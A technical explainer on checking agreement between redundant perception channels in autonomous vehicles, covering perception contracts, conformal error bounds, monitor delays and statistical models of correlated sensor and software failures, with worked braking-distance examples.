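Suppose a vehicle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and heavy fog can make both the camera and the lidar faulty. Although fog is a single cause, f has to be at least 2 because it can affect two channels. Masking two faults takes five channels, but adding two cameras would not help, because fog would affect them too and f would rise to 4. The vehicle would need channels that keep working in fog, or would have to avoid driving in fog.

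Antonante and colleagues offer a statistical alternative to a fixed limit on faults. They use examples labelled with ground truth to calculate an upper bound on the average number of failures that the monitor will misjudge. The bound assumes that future situations come from the same distribution as the examples, and it doesn't limit how many metres an estimate may be off.

Proofs about individual channels can justify f. If k of the n channels have proved error bounds, at most n − k can be faulty, and masking with Marzullo's method then requires k to be more than half of n. But if the designer knows which channels have proofs, the overlap of their intervals contains the true value, and comparing it with the unproved channels cannot tighten it, as in the two-channel case. A fault limit therefore helps only when it makes a claim about the unproved channels.

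## Using an agreement check inside a closed-loop safety proof

Whether an error bound is good enough depends on what the vehicle does with the estimate. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². With perfect perception, the controller could wait until the obstacle was that far away. If the distance estimate can be up to 1.5 m too long, the controller has to start braking when the estimate falls to 20.25 m.

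The safety argument for this rule needs a proof that the car stops in time as long as the perception error never exceeds a bound E, here 1.5 m, and separate evidence that the error stays within E. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

The controller's half of the proof is easy here. While the estimate is above 20.25 m, the true distance is above 18.75 m, so a car still at full speed always has room to stop. This holds for any pattern of errors up to E. It also depends on braking strength, because at 4 m/s² on a wet road the car would need about 28 m to stop.

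In general, it is hard to determine how large E can safely be. *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, a thesis from TU Dortmund, points out that whether a perception error leads to dangerous behaviour depends on the rest of the software and on the driving situation. For the braking car, a 10 m error is harmless when the obstacle is 200 m away but causes a crash when it is 20 m away.

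### Perception contracts

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write the whole loop as one equation:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e)))).

Here xₜ is the true state of the vehicle at time t, and e stands for conditions such as lighting. The camera s produces an image, the neural network h turns it into an estimate, the controller g chooses an action, and f describes how the vehicle moves in response.

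The difficult parts are s and h, because nobody can write down how a road scene becomes an image or what a network should do with every possible image. Hsieh and colleagues replace both with a function M that maps each true state to the set of all estimates that perception might produce. For the braking car, M(x) would be the interval from x − 1.5 m to x + 1.5 m.

They then look for an invariant, a set of safe states that the vehicle cannot leave once inside. From any state in the set, and for any estimate that M allows there, the next state must also be in the set.

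*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) gives the two conditions that make M a perception contract:

- **Conformance:** the output of the real perception system always lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the loop meets its safety requirement when M takes the place of perception.

Together, these imply that the real system is safe. Perception only has to conform in states that the vehicle reaches, but which states it reaches depends on perception. To avoid circular reasoning, the paper, which applies the method to automated aircraft landing, starts with a very rough set that is certain to include every reachable state. If perception conforms throughout that set, the contract can be used to prove much stronger requirements.

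A contract can allow larger errors in some states than in others. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, allow any error that the system can tolerate in its current state. A car in the middle of its lane and parallel to the road can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge of the lane.

How much error is tolerable also depends on how strict the invariant is. Astorga and colleagues first required a lane-keeping car to move closer to the centre line at every step. Near the line, even a tiny perception error can make the car appear to be on the wrong side, so the controller steers the wrong way. They therefore dropped the requirement for cars already close to the centre. They had divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. With the same perception system and images, the number of regions where every training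 image led to a safe action rose from 22 to 30.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from staying within a safe set to converging on a target. It uses such contracts to find the environmental conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable.

### Testing whether perception conforms

Engineers can prove correctness with standard tools, but they can only test whether perception conforms to the contract. As Astorga and colleagues explain, this is because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true states.

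Hsieh and colleagues derive the contract's error allowance from the safety requirement. For each small region of states, they fit a linear formula to the network's typical output, which accounts for any regular bias. They then use an optimisation program to find how far the output can stray from that formula before the controller's action would break the invariant, and this distance becomes the region's error allowance. They also measure the share of real outputs that fall within the allowance.

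Hsieh and colleagues tested the method in simulation on LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. With the finest division into regions, over 90% of the outputs fell within the allowance in several regions. Near the centre of the lane very few did, because the invariant left almost no room for error there. They warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the system is safe, because the test images may not represent real road conditions.

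The later journal version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, states that the safety proof depends on the strong assumption that M covers everything the real perception system does, and that proving this is well beyond current verification techniques.

A contract can also serve as a monitor. In one of Astorga and colleagues' examples, LaneNet mistakes a three-lane road for a two-lane road. The error does no immediate harm at low speed, but the contract still flags it because the error would break the invariant at a higher speed. Each check takes about 0.003 seconds.

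However, the check compares the estimate with the true state, so it works only where extra sensors can measure the car's actual position, such as on a test track. On an ordinary road, the check would have to use a second channel instead of the true state.

### The premises behind an agreement check

Suppose the braking car has two channels, each with an error bound ε of 1.0 m, and at most one is faulty. If they agree to within τ, both estimates are within ε + τ of the truth, by the earlier two-channel algebra. The estimates meet the contract if ε + τ ≤ E, so with E = 1.5 m, τ can be at most 0.5 m.

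The full argument needs more than this inequality:

| Premise | Can a monitor check it during operation? |
|---|---|
| A working channel's error is at most ε | No. This takes ground truth, so engineers have to test it beforehand. |
| At most f channels are faulty, and at least f + 1 agree | Only in part. A monitor can count the channels that agree, but it has to assume the fault limit. |
| The readings describe the same moment | In part. A monitor can compare timestamps, but it has to assume that the clocks are right. |
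| The readings describe the same object | In part. A monitor can compare positions, sizes and speeds, but a wrong match can pass. |
| The readings differ by no more than τ | Yes. |
| ε + τ ≤ E | Yes, although engineers can settle this at the design stage if the numbers are fixed. |
| The fallback is safe if the channels disagree | In part. Engineers prove it for a set of states, and a monitor can check only whether the estimated state is in that set. |

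The first two premises depend on each other. A larger ε makes the fault limit easier to justify but leaves less room for τ. At ε = 1.5 m, the braking car would have no tolerance left.

A time mismatch between the channels' readings can hide an error. Suppose the obstacle is now 40.0 m away and channel 2 supplies a perfect reading that is 0.1 s old. The car has travelled 1.5 m since then, so the reading is 41.5 m. If channel 1 reads 42.0 m, the two differ by only 0.5 m and the monitor reports agreement, but channel 1 is 2.0 m off, which is more than E allows. Widening the interval of an old reading, as Marzullo does, would account for this delay.

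Matching objects is harder because each channel usually reports a list of them. If a pedestrian is standing next to a parked van, the camera might detect only the pedestrian, at 20.0 m, and the lidar only the van, at 20.3 m. Software that pairs objects by distance would treat these as two readings of one object and report agreement. Both distances may be accurate, but each channel has missed an object.

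If neither channel detects an object, there are no distance estimates to compare. The safety proof therefore needs a guarantee that perception detects the object, in addition to a bound on distance errors. Agreement that the road is empty does not provide that guarantee, as the deer in Antonante and colleagues' simulation showed.

Published proofs often leave such premises out. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and checking during operation, and collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption by type. Only 8.5% of the labels were for sensing and perception combined, compared with 53.8% for models. Timing and faults each made up less than 6%.

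Safety was the most common guarantee in the survey, yet perception assumptions appeared less often with safety guarantees than with performance or feasibility guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many proofs assume accurate sensing without saying so. One exception they describe is a safety proof that states how many measurements may go missing within any window of a given length.

### False alarms and cautious control

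A tolerance of 0.5 m is well below 2ε (2.0 m here), so the monitor will often raise an alarm even when both channels are working. If the channels' errors are independent and equally likely to take any value from −1.0 m to +1.0 m, the channels will differ by more than 0.5 m in 56% of checks, so a car that stopped at every alarm would make very little progress.

Engineers have several ways to reduce the number of alarms:

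- **Use the midpoint.** Its error is at most ε + τ/2, so τ can rise to 1.0 m with the same E. The alarm rate falls to 25%.
- **Brake earlier.** With τ = 2.0 m, two working channels never cause an alarm. The midpoint's error can then reach 2.0 m, so the car has to start braking at an estimated distance of 20.75 m.
- **Use the shorter distance.** If at least one channel is good, the shorter reading is never more than ε too long, whether or not the channels agree. The car can start braking at 19.75 m.

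The last option follows the same cautious rule as Marzullo's relief valve. It can avoid the obstacle without an agreement check, but it still needs one good channel. A faulty channel can also stop the car by falsely reporting a close obstacle. The method works only when the danger lies in one direction. In lane keeping, an error to either side can be dangerous, so no reading is always the safer choice.

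*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, posted in September 2026, applies the same kind of caution to a single perception system. For each estimate, a neural network predicts a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest one.

The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. Without the correction, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of them, all in rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the average journey by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set, so the paper's safety theorem did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

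### Delay and the fallback

A monitor also takes time to respond. At 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 3 m during a 0.2 s delay, which is twice the allowance for perception error. The controller therefore has to start braking when the estimate is 23.25 m instead of 20.25 m.

If the engineers overlook the delay, the car can reach the worst case of 18.75 m from the obstacle and travel another 3 m before it starts to brake. It then hits the obstacle at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

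Such a delay can come from waiting for the slower of two sensors or from trying to suppress false alarms. If the channels report every 0.1 s and the monitor reacts only after three disagreements in a row, it reacts 0.2 s later than it would after the first. Running the monitor alongside the controller doesn't remove the problem, because the controller would then act on an estimate the monitor had not yet confirmed.

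When the channels disagree, the car has no current certified distance and must rely on the last one on which they agreed and how far it has travelled since. If the last certified estimate was above 23.25 m, the true distance was above 21.75 m. After another 0.2 s at full speed, the true distance is still above 18.75 m, so an emergency stop works. Waiting longer for the channels to agree again would use up the remaining margin.

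An emergency stop has the advantage of needing no further information about the obstacle. To pull over to the side of the road, the vehicle needs that information and can't safely rely on the channels that have just disagreed. However, stopping creates a danger if there is traffic behind.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a simulated robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. The robot's perception system outputs a set of possible positions and headings, designed to contain the true combination with a chosen probability. A safety program called a shield allows only actions that are acceptable for every possibility in the set, so sometimes no action is left and the robot is stuck.

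When the researchers raised the chosen probability from 95% to 99% and then 99.5%, the robot failed less often but became very likely to get stuck. A stricter agreement tolerance has the same effect on a car. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot could halt, take another reading or call a human operator, but they do not analyze what happens next.

### Contracts that hold with a chosen probability

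A learned channel rarely has a proved ε. Conformal prediction, which Scarbro and colleagues used to build their sets, gives a statistical bound instead. Engineers collect N examples with ground truth, calculate the error in each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, they take the error in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 examples and α = 0.01, the bound is the 990th smallest error. A new error is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of falling within the bound. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them would have been equally likely. Examples drawn independently from the same mix of conditions meet this requirement, but it fails if the old examples were all recorded in summer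 and the new one comes from a snowstorm.

The method cannot guarantee an error probability below 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of examples with ground truth. A bound that fails at most once in a million frames would therefore need at least 999,999 such examples.

A single bound for all conditions also has to cover the difficult ones, such as high speeds, where a camera image may blur, or certain angles, at which some lidar beams may reflect badly. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, posted December 2025) uses an optimisation program to divide the possible states into regions and give each one its own bound.

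The researchers then calculate every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within these bounds, and check that none is unsafe. They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the set of reachable states was significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds varied only with time. A smaller set makes it easier to prove safety when the vehicle is in fact safe.

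### Why average coverage does not apply to agreeing frames

Conformal prediction guarantees how often the bound holds on average over all frames. A car with an agreement monitor relies on the estimates only when the channels agree, and the bound may hold less often in those frames.

Suppose that channel 1 is within its bound in 9,900 of 10,000 frames. The monitor uses the strict 0.5 m tolerance from the braking example, so the channels agree in only about 4,330 of these frames (44%). In the other 100 frames, fog gives both channels a similar error, and they agree in 90 of them. The bound then fails in 90 of the 4,420 frames with agreement, or 2.0%, which is twice the overall rate of 1%.

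If the two channels had separate causes of error, they might agree in only one of those 100 frames. The failure rate among agreeing frames would then be about 0.02%. Channel 1 has the same 99% coverage in both cases, so we can't tell from its coverage alone whether agreement makes an estimate more or less trustworthy.

If the error bound fails in at most a share α of all frames, its failure rate among frames where the channels agree is at most α divided by the share of frames with agreement. In the example, this limit is 0.01/0.442, or about 2.3%. The limit falls as the channels agree more often, but never below α, which is 1% here.

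To get a guarantee for frames where the channels agree, engineers can calibrate the bound on those frames alone. They still need ground truth for each frame, and the data must contain shared errors about as often as they occur on the road. The bound will not reflect any common cause of error that is missing from the data.

The vehicle's own actions can also change the mix of frames. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing the robot at random positions on the taxiway. Once the shield chooses the robot's actions, the robot visits some positions more often than others, so the original calibration may no longer apply. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new data with the shield in place and recalibrating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee they want.

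### From one frame to a whole drive

At ten frames per second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames. If the error bound has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in each frame, the chance of at least one failure in the hour is at most 36,000 times that, or 3.6%. This limit, called the union bound, holds even if failures in different frames are related.

To keep the chance of any failure in an hour below 1%, each frame would need a failure probability of about 0.28 in a million. With conformal prediction, that would take around 3.6 million examples. Geng and colleagues note that bounds calculated this way become too loose to be practical over long periods. Newer methods treat a whole journey as one example and find a bound that holds from start to finish. With 999 recorded journeys, engineers could get a 99% guarantee for the next one, but a 1% chance of violating the contract on each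 journey would still be high for a car.

Small risks add up even when perception is perfect. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if their shield keeps the risk of each action at or below λ, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the system never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1, one of the values they tested, this bound is 96% after 30 steps.

A single bad frame rarely causes a crash, so the probability of at least one failure can overstate the danger. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) instead look for patterns of errors across several frames, such as missing objects within 20 m in at least 30% of the frames in a drive. For each hazardous situation, such as turning left in front of oncoming traffic, they combine upper bounds on how often the situation occurs, how often the error pattern occurs and how often a crash follows.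 The resulting bound on crashes assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

The timing of errors matters for agreement checks because a cause shared by the channels often lasts for many frames. At 10 frames per second, an error rate of 0.1% means 36 bad frames in an hour. If they occur one at a time, the controller may barely react to them. If fog causes all 36 in a row, the channels may agree for the full 3.6 s, during which the braking car travels 54 m.

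### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A monitor can't confirm every assumption, but it might estimate how likely each one is to hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) first prove that a system is safe under a set of assumptions joined by "and" and "or". A separate monitor then estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and a formula combines these estimates into one level of confidence in the proof.

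If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to estimate the probability that both do is to multiply their probabilities. Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. One monitor checked whether the vehicle's state was within the range covered by the proof, and the other checked whether recent measurements fitted the model of its motion.

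Calibration error is the average gap between a monitor's confidence that the system is safe and how often the system was actually safe. For the car, the combined monitor had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.285 and 0.241 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the combined monitor's error was 0.107, compared with 0.111 and 0.239, so combining them barely improved on the better monitor. An average gap of over ten percentage points may be acceptable for an early warning, but it is far too large to support a claim about one failure in a million.

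Ruchkin and colleagues use redundant sensors as their example of assumptions joined by "or", since the system is safe if at least one sensor works. Neither of their experiments tested a pair of redundant sensors. When two sensors each work with probability 0.99, the probability that at least one works is 0.9999 if they fail independently, but only 0.99 if they always fail together.

Ruchkin and colleagues assume a form of independence between assumptions, and describe it as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. For two sensors joined by "or", a shared cause makes the calculated confidence too high. When both assumptions have to hold, it makes the calculated confidence too low. If each holds with probability 0.99 and the two always fail together, the true probability that both hold is 0.99, but multiplying gives 0.9801. Multiplication can therefore be cautious when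 every premise must hold, but not when the claim is that at least one of two redundant channels is good.

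## Probability models of channels failing together

Testing two channels separately shows how often each is faulty, but a claim about their agreement depends on the probability that both are faulty at the same time. That joint probability can take a wide range of values for the same individual probabilities.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Suppose that channel 1 is faulty in one frame in 100 and channel 2 in one frame in 1,000. Both can be faulty only in frames where channel 2 is, so the joint probability is at most one in 1,000. For n channels with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

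P(all channels faulty) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

This limit requires no assumption about how the failures are related. The joint probability of failure reaches it if all the other channels fail on every scene where the best channel fails. At the other extreme, rare failures may never overlap, and the joint probability is then zero. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the equivalent limits for the probability that all components of a system succeed and constructs, for each limit, a case that reaches it.

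Without further assumptions, a majority vote among three channels can be wrong more often than any one of them. If each channel is faulty in one frame in 1,000, there are on average three channel faults per 1,000 frames. The majority can be wrong only when at least two channels are faulty, which can happen in at most 1.5 frames per 1,000. Two channels are faulty that often if failures always come in pairs and each of the three possible pairs fails together in one frame in 2,000. The fault limit f = 1 is then exceeded 50% more often than any single channel is faulty.

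### Independence and correlation

If two channels fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product p₁p₂, as in the earlier two-channel example. Otherwise, it is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the failures, which is positive if they coincide more often than independent failures would and negative if they coincide less often.

The correlation ρ is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, consider two neural networks with the same small failure probability p. The system fails if both networks are wrong, so

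p(system) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p².

For p = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both are wrong | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 101 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 500 times |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 times |

A correlation of 0.01 between sensor errors, negligible in many fields, matters when errors are rare, as Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. When errors are rare enough, the correlation ρ is approximately the probability that one sensor is wrong given that the other is. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that about one failure in 100 is shared. If each sensor failed once in a million frames and the failures were independent, only about one failure in a million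 would be shared.

Correlation can help when a single failure is enough to make the whole fail, as with the earlier assumptions joined by "and". *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains why this happens in tasks with several steps: errors cluster on the same hard tasks, so more of the other tasks finish without an error.

The same clustering can make an agreement monitor less useful while making it appear to perform better. With p = 0.001 and independent failures, exactly one channel is faulty in about 0.2% of frames. At ρ = 0.5, that share falls to 0.1%, so the monitor raises about half as many alarms about real faults, while both channels are faulty 500 times as often.

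### Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same task without communicating, and a vote selects the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the ideal benefit depends entirely on the faults being independent, and that programmers with similar training or reference materials tend to make the same misinterpretations.

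Even when teams have nothing in common, their programs can be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this with a model in which some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs teams might write that would fail on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function.

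Pick two programs at random and independently. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in operation gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The term (E[θ])² is the product that independence predicts. The variance is never negative, so the true average can only be equal or higher.

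Suppose two teams each write a program that fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Each program's average failure probability is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If failures were independent across all inputs, the joint failure probability would be 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶. But on the difficult 1%, both programs fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the overall joint failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. This is 100 times higher than the independent estimate, even though neither team influenced the other.

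The variance in this example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. The correlation arises because one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. The failures are independent for any given input and become correlated only when we average over inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if all inputs are equally difficult, apart from inputs with zero probability. The level of difficulty doesn't matter, so failures are still independent if each input makes 30% of programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect of varying difficulty with two coins that each land on tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands on tails half the time, but both land on tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected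 if they were independent.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example where a second program brings little benefit. The example has five possible inputs, with difficulties from 0 to 0.7. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and both programs in a pair fail with probability 0.0037. If they failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.000034.

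Adding programs to a majority vote reduces its failure probability, but by less than the independence model predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs never cause a program to fail, and the average failure probability of a program is 2 in 10,000. Getting the vote's failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 programs under their model, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

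On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The failure probability of a very large group is therefore at least the share of such inputs. If no such inputs exist, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

A recent measure of how much voting helps can hide this problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the reliability gain from a majority vote divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. Suppose single programs fail with probability 0.001 and a vote among three fails with probability 0.0001. If failures were independent, the vote would fail with probability 0.000003, so the actual vote achieves 90% of the expected gain. But its failure probability, which a safety claim depends on, is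 33 times the predicted value.

For perception, the inputs are scenes, and θ(x) is the share of networks a development process might produce that would exceed their error bound in scene x. Low sun or spray on the road could make θ high. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same kind of model to systems other than software.

The model describes averages over all the programs that teams might write, so a particular pair can have failures that never overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee point out. Littlewood and colleagues add that the variance is practically impossible to estimate for a new project, because measuring θ(x) would take many independently developed programs. The model is a good reason not to assume that programs fail independently, but it doesn't supply the probability that two of them fail together.

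### Channels with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, so

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative if inputs difficult for method A tend to be easy for method B. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

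Suppose that a camera is faulty with probability 0.1 in 1% of scenes, such as those with low sun, and a lidar is faulty with probability 0.1 in 1% of scenes, such as those with heavy spray. Neither fails in other scenes, and given the scene they fail independently. The joint probability then depends on how often the two conditions occur together:

| Share of scenes that are difficult for both | Probability that both are faulty |
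|---|---|
| 1% (the same scenes) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01% | 10⁻⁶, as under independence |
| None | 0 |

To claim that this pair fails independently, an engineer would have to show that low sun and heavy spray coincide in no more than 0.01% of scenes. A wet road at sunset could easily make them coincide more often. But even if they coincided ten times as often, in 0.1% of scenes, the camera and lidar would fail together a tenth as often as two channels with the same weakness.

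Littlewood and colleagues say the advantage over independence may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", because nobody can currently justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. They also warn against judging a pair by its diversity alone. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a pair with one version from each can fail more often than two versions built with method A.

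Littlewood and Miller find an optimal way to assign methods to versions for some systems that need only one working version. With five versions and three equally good methods, using two methods twice and the third once is better than using any one method three times. There seems to be no simple rule for systems that need two of three versions to be right, and Littlewood and colleagues report that mixing methods can make such a system worse.

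Diversity can also shrink during development. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If two perception teams correct every mistake they find in the same set of recorded scenes, both teams' remaining mistakes will be in scenes missing from that set.

### When wrong distances match

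Eckhardt and Lee count two failures as coincident even if the wrong outputs differ, because they assume the system has no safe state to fall back on. A car that can stop when its channels disagree is in danger only if both channels are wrong and their readings match. Wrong distances with unrelated causes rarely match.

Suppose each channel is wrong with probability 0.01 and a wrong reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 100 m range. If the channels fail independently, both are wrong with probability 10⁻⁴. With τ = 1 m, the second wrong reading matches the first only if it falls within a metre on either side, which happens about 2% of the time. The probability of two matching wrong readings is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

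If a shared cause, such as a reflective surface, also gives both channels nearly the same error with probability 10⁻³, this shared error is 500 times as likely as an accidental match. When the channels agree, the chance that both are wrong is then about 0.1%. A single channel is wrong with probability 1%, so the agreement check reduces the risk by a factor of 10. Without the shared cause, it would reduce the risk by a factor of about 5,000.

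Cutting τ to 0.1 m would make accidental matches ten times rarer, and adding a third independent channel would reduce their probability to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neither change would reduce the total much, because the shared cause would still produce matching errors with probability 10⁻³ if it also affected the third channel.

The calculation also assumes that wrong readings are spread evenly, but in a given scene a few errors are often more likely than the rest. Two channels that miss a motorcycle for unrelated reasons may both report the distance to the lorry behind it, and so agree. If all wrong readings were of this kind, independent failures would match with probability 10⁻⁴ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate depends on independent errors in the readings as well as independent failures.

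### When more agreement lowers confidence

Under some conditions, each additional agreeing measurement makes a conclusion less believable. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a Roman pot that may come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element typical of British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these pots test positive 90% of the time, wherever they were made.

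If both origins are equally likely at the start, five positive results in a row raise the probability of a British origin to about 95%. Further positive results lower it, to about 62% after 20 in total and eventually towards 50%. An ordinary British pot would give 20 positive results in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts, so such a run suggests that the pot came from one of the unusual makers, whose pots' test results don't depend on origin.

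Gunn and colleagues find the same effect with witnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up. If 1% of line-ups are biased towards the suspect and the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. They point out that under ancient Jewish law, a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict.

This decline occurs only if the hidden failure produces agreement more consistently than normal operation does. With τ of at least 2ε, working channels always agree, so a long run of agreement is not evidence of a shared failure. It can be evidence under a stricter tolerance, because working channels then sometimes disagree. In the earlier braking example, where τ was 0.5 m, two working channels agreed in only 44% of frames. Suppose that a shared failure has a probability of 0.1%, lasts for ten frames and makes the channels agree in 90%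 of those frames.

Ten agreements in a row then have a probability of about 0.00026 if the channels are working and 0.35 if they share a failure. Such a run raises the probability of a shared failure from 0.1% to about 58%. A monitor could treat the run as a warning, in line with Gunn and colleagues' recommendation to set both upper and lower limits on agreement. The calculation assumes that the errors of working channels vary independently from frame to frame. If the errors change slowly, long runs of agreement are normal and are much weaker evidence of a shared failure.

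A rare shared failure also limits how far repeated checks can reduce the risk of error. Gunn and colleagues consider a standard test for prime numbers that wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. In theory, 64 rounds reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number, and they estimate the probability of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month without a restart. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical risk, and further rounds cannot reduce it because they all run the same damaged program.

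### A channel that may be perfect

In one special case, engineers can multiply two probabilities even though some inputs are harder than others. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel A and a channel B that is simple enough to be "perfect", meaning free of any fault that could cause a critical failure. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler.

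Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random occasion when it has to act, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, so it says nothing about whether A fails on this particular occasion. If p_A and p_B are known,

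P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

A difficult input makes an imperfect B more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether B is imperfect, so the usual objection to multiplying the probabilities doesn't apply here.

The result extends to an agreement check. If "perfect" means that channel B never exceeds its error bound ε, two agreeing channels can have a midpoint error above ε + τ/2 only if A is faulty and B is imperfect. With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the probability of such an error is at most 10⁻⁵.

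Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and the same doubt may affect both estimates. If channel A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the requirements for channel B may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both channels, and assume that both are certain to fail if such a cause exists:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

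where P_A and P_B are the assessors' best estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failures. In the example, the total is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making P_A or P_B smaller could at most halve it.

This approach suits few perception channels. Evidence that a channel is perfect would include a formal specification and a proof that the channel meets it. The lidar algorithm in *Synergistic Simplex*, which is guaranteed to detect obstacles above a certain height, comes close for that narrow task. A neural network that is expected to be wrong on some inputs is imperfect by definition.

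The probability p_B also differs from an ordinary failure rate. If a fleet uses the same channel B and p_B is 0.01, there is a 1% chance that channel B is imperfect in every vehicle. If it is, the fleet would in the worst case fail as often as channel A does alone. The product is an average over what assessors believe about the design, so adding vehicles does not average out the risk.

### How much data it takes to show independence

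If we could safely assume that channels fail independently, redundancy would make testing much easier. About 3,000 random frames without a failure show with 95% confidence that a channel fails less than once in 1,000 frames. Two such channels would give a system that fails less than once in a million frames, and showing this by testing the system directly would take about three million frames.

Gottschalk and colleagues apply this reasoning to automated cars that have to be safer than human drivers. In their most favourable scenario, direct testing takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames, and the labelling alone costs over a trillion euros. Testing takes 52 million frames with two independent subsystems and 1.5 million with three. A correlation of only 0.01 between two subsystems raises the number from 52 million to 37 billion.

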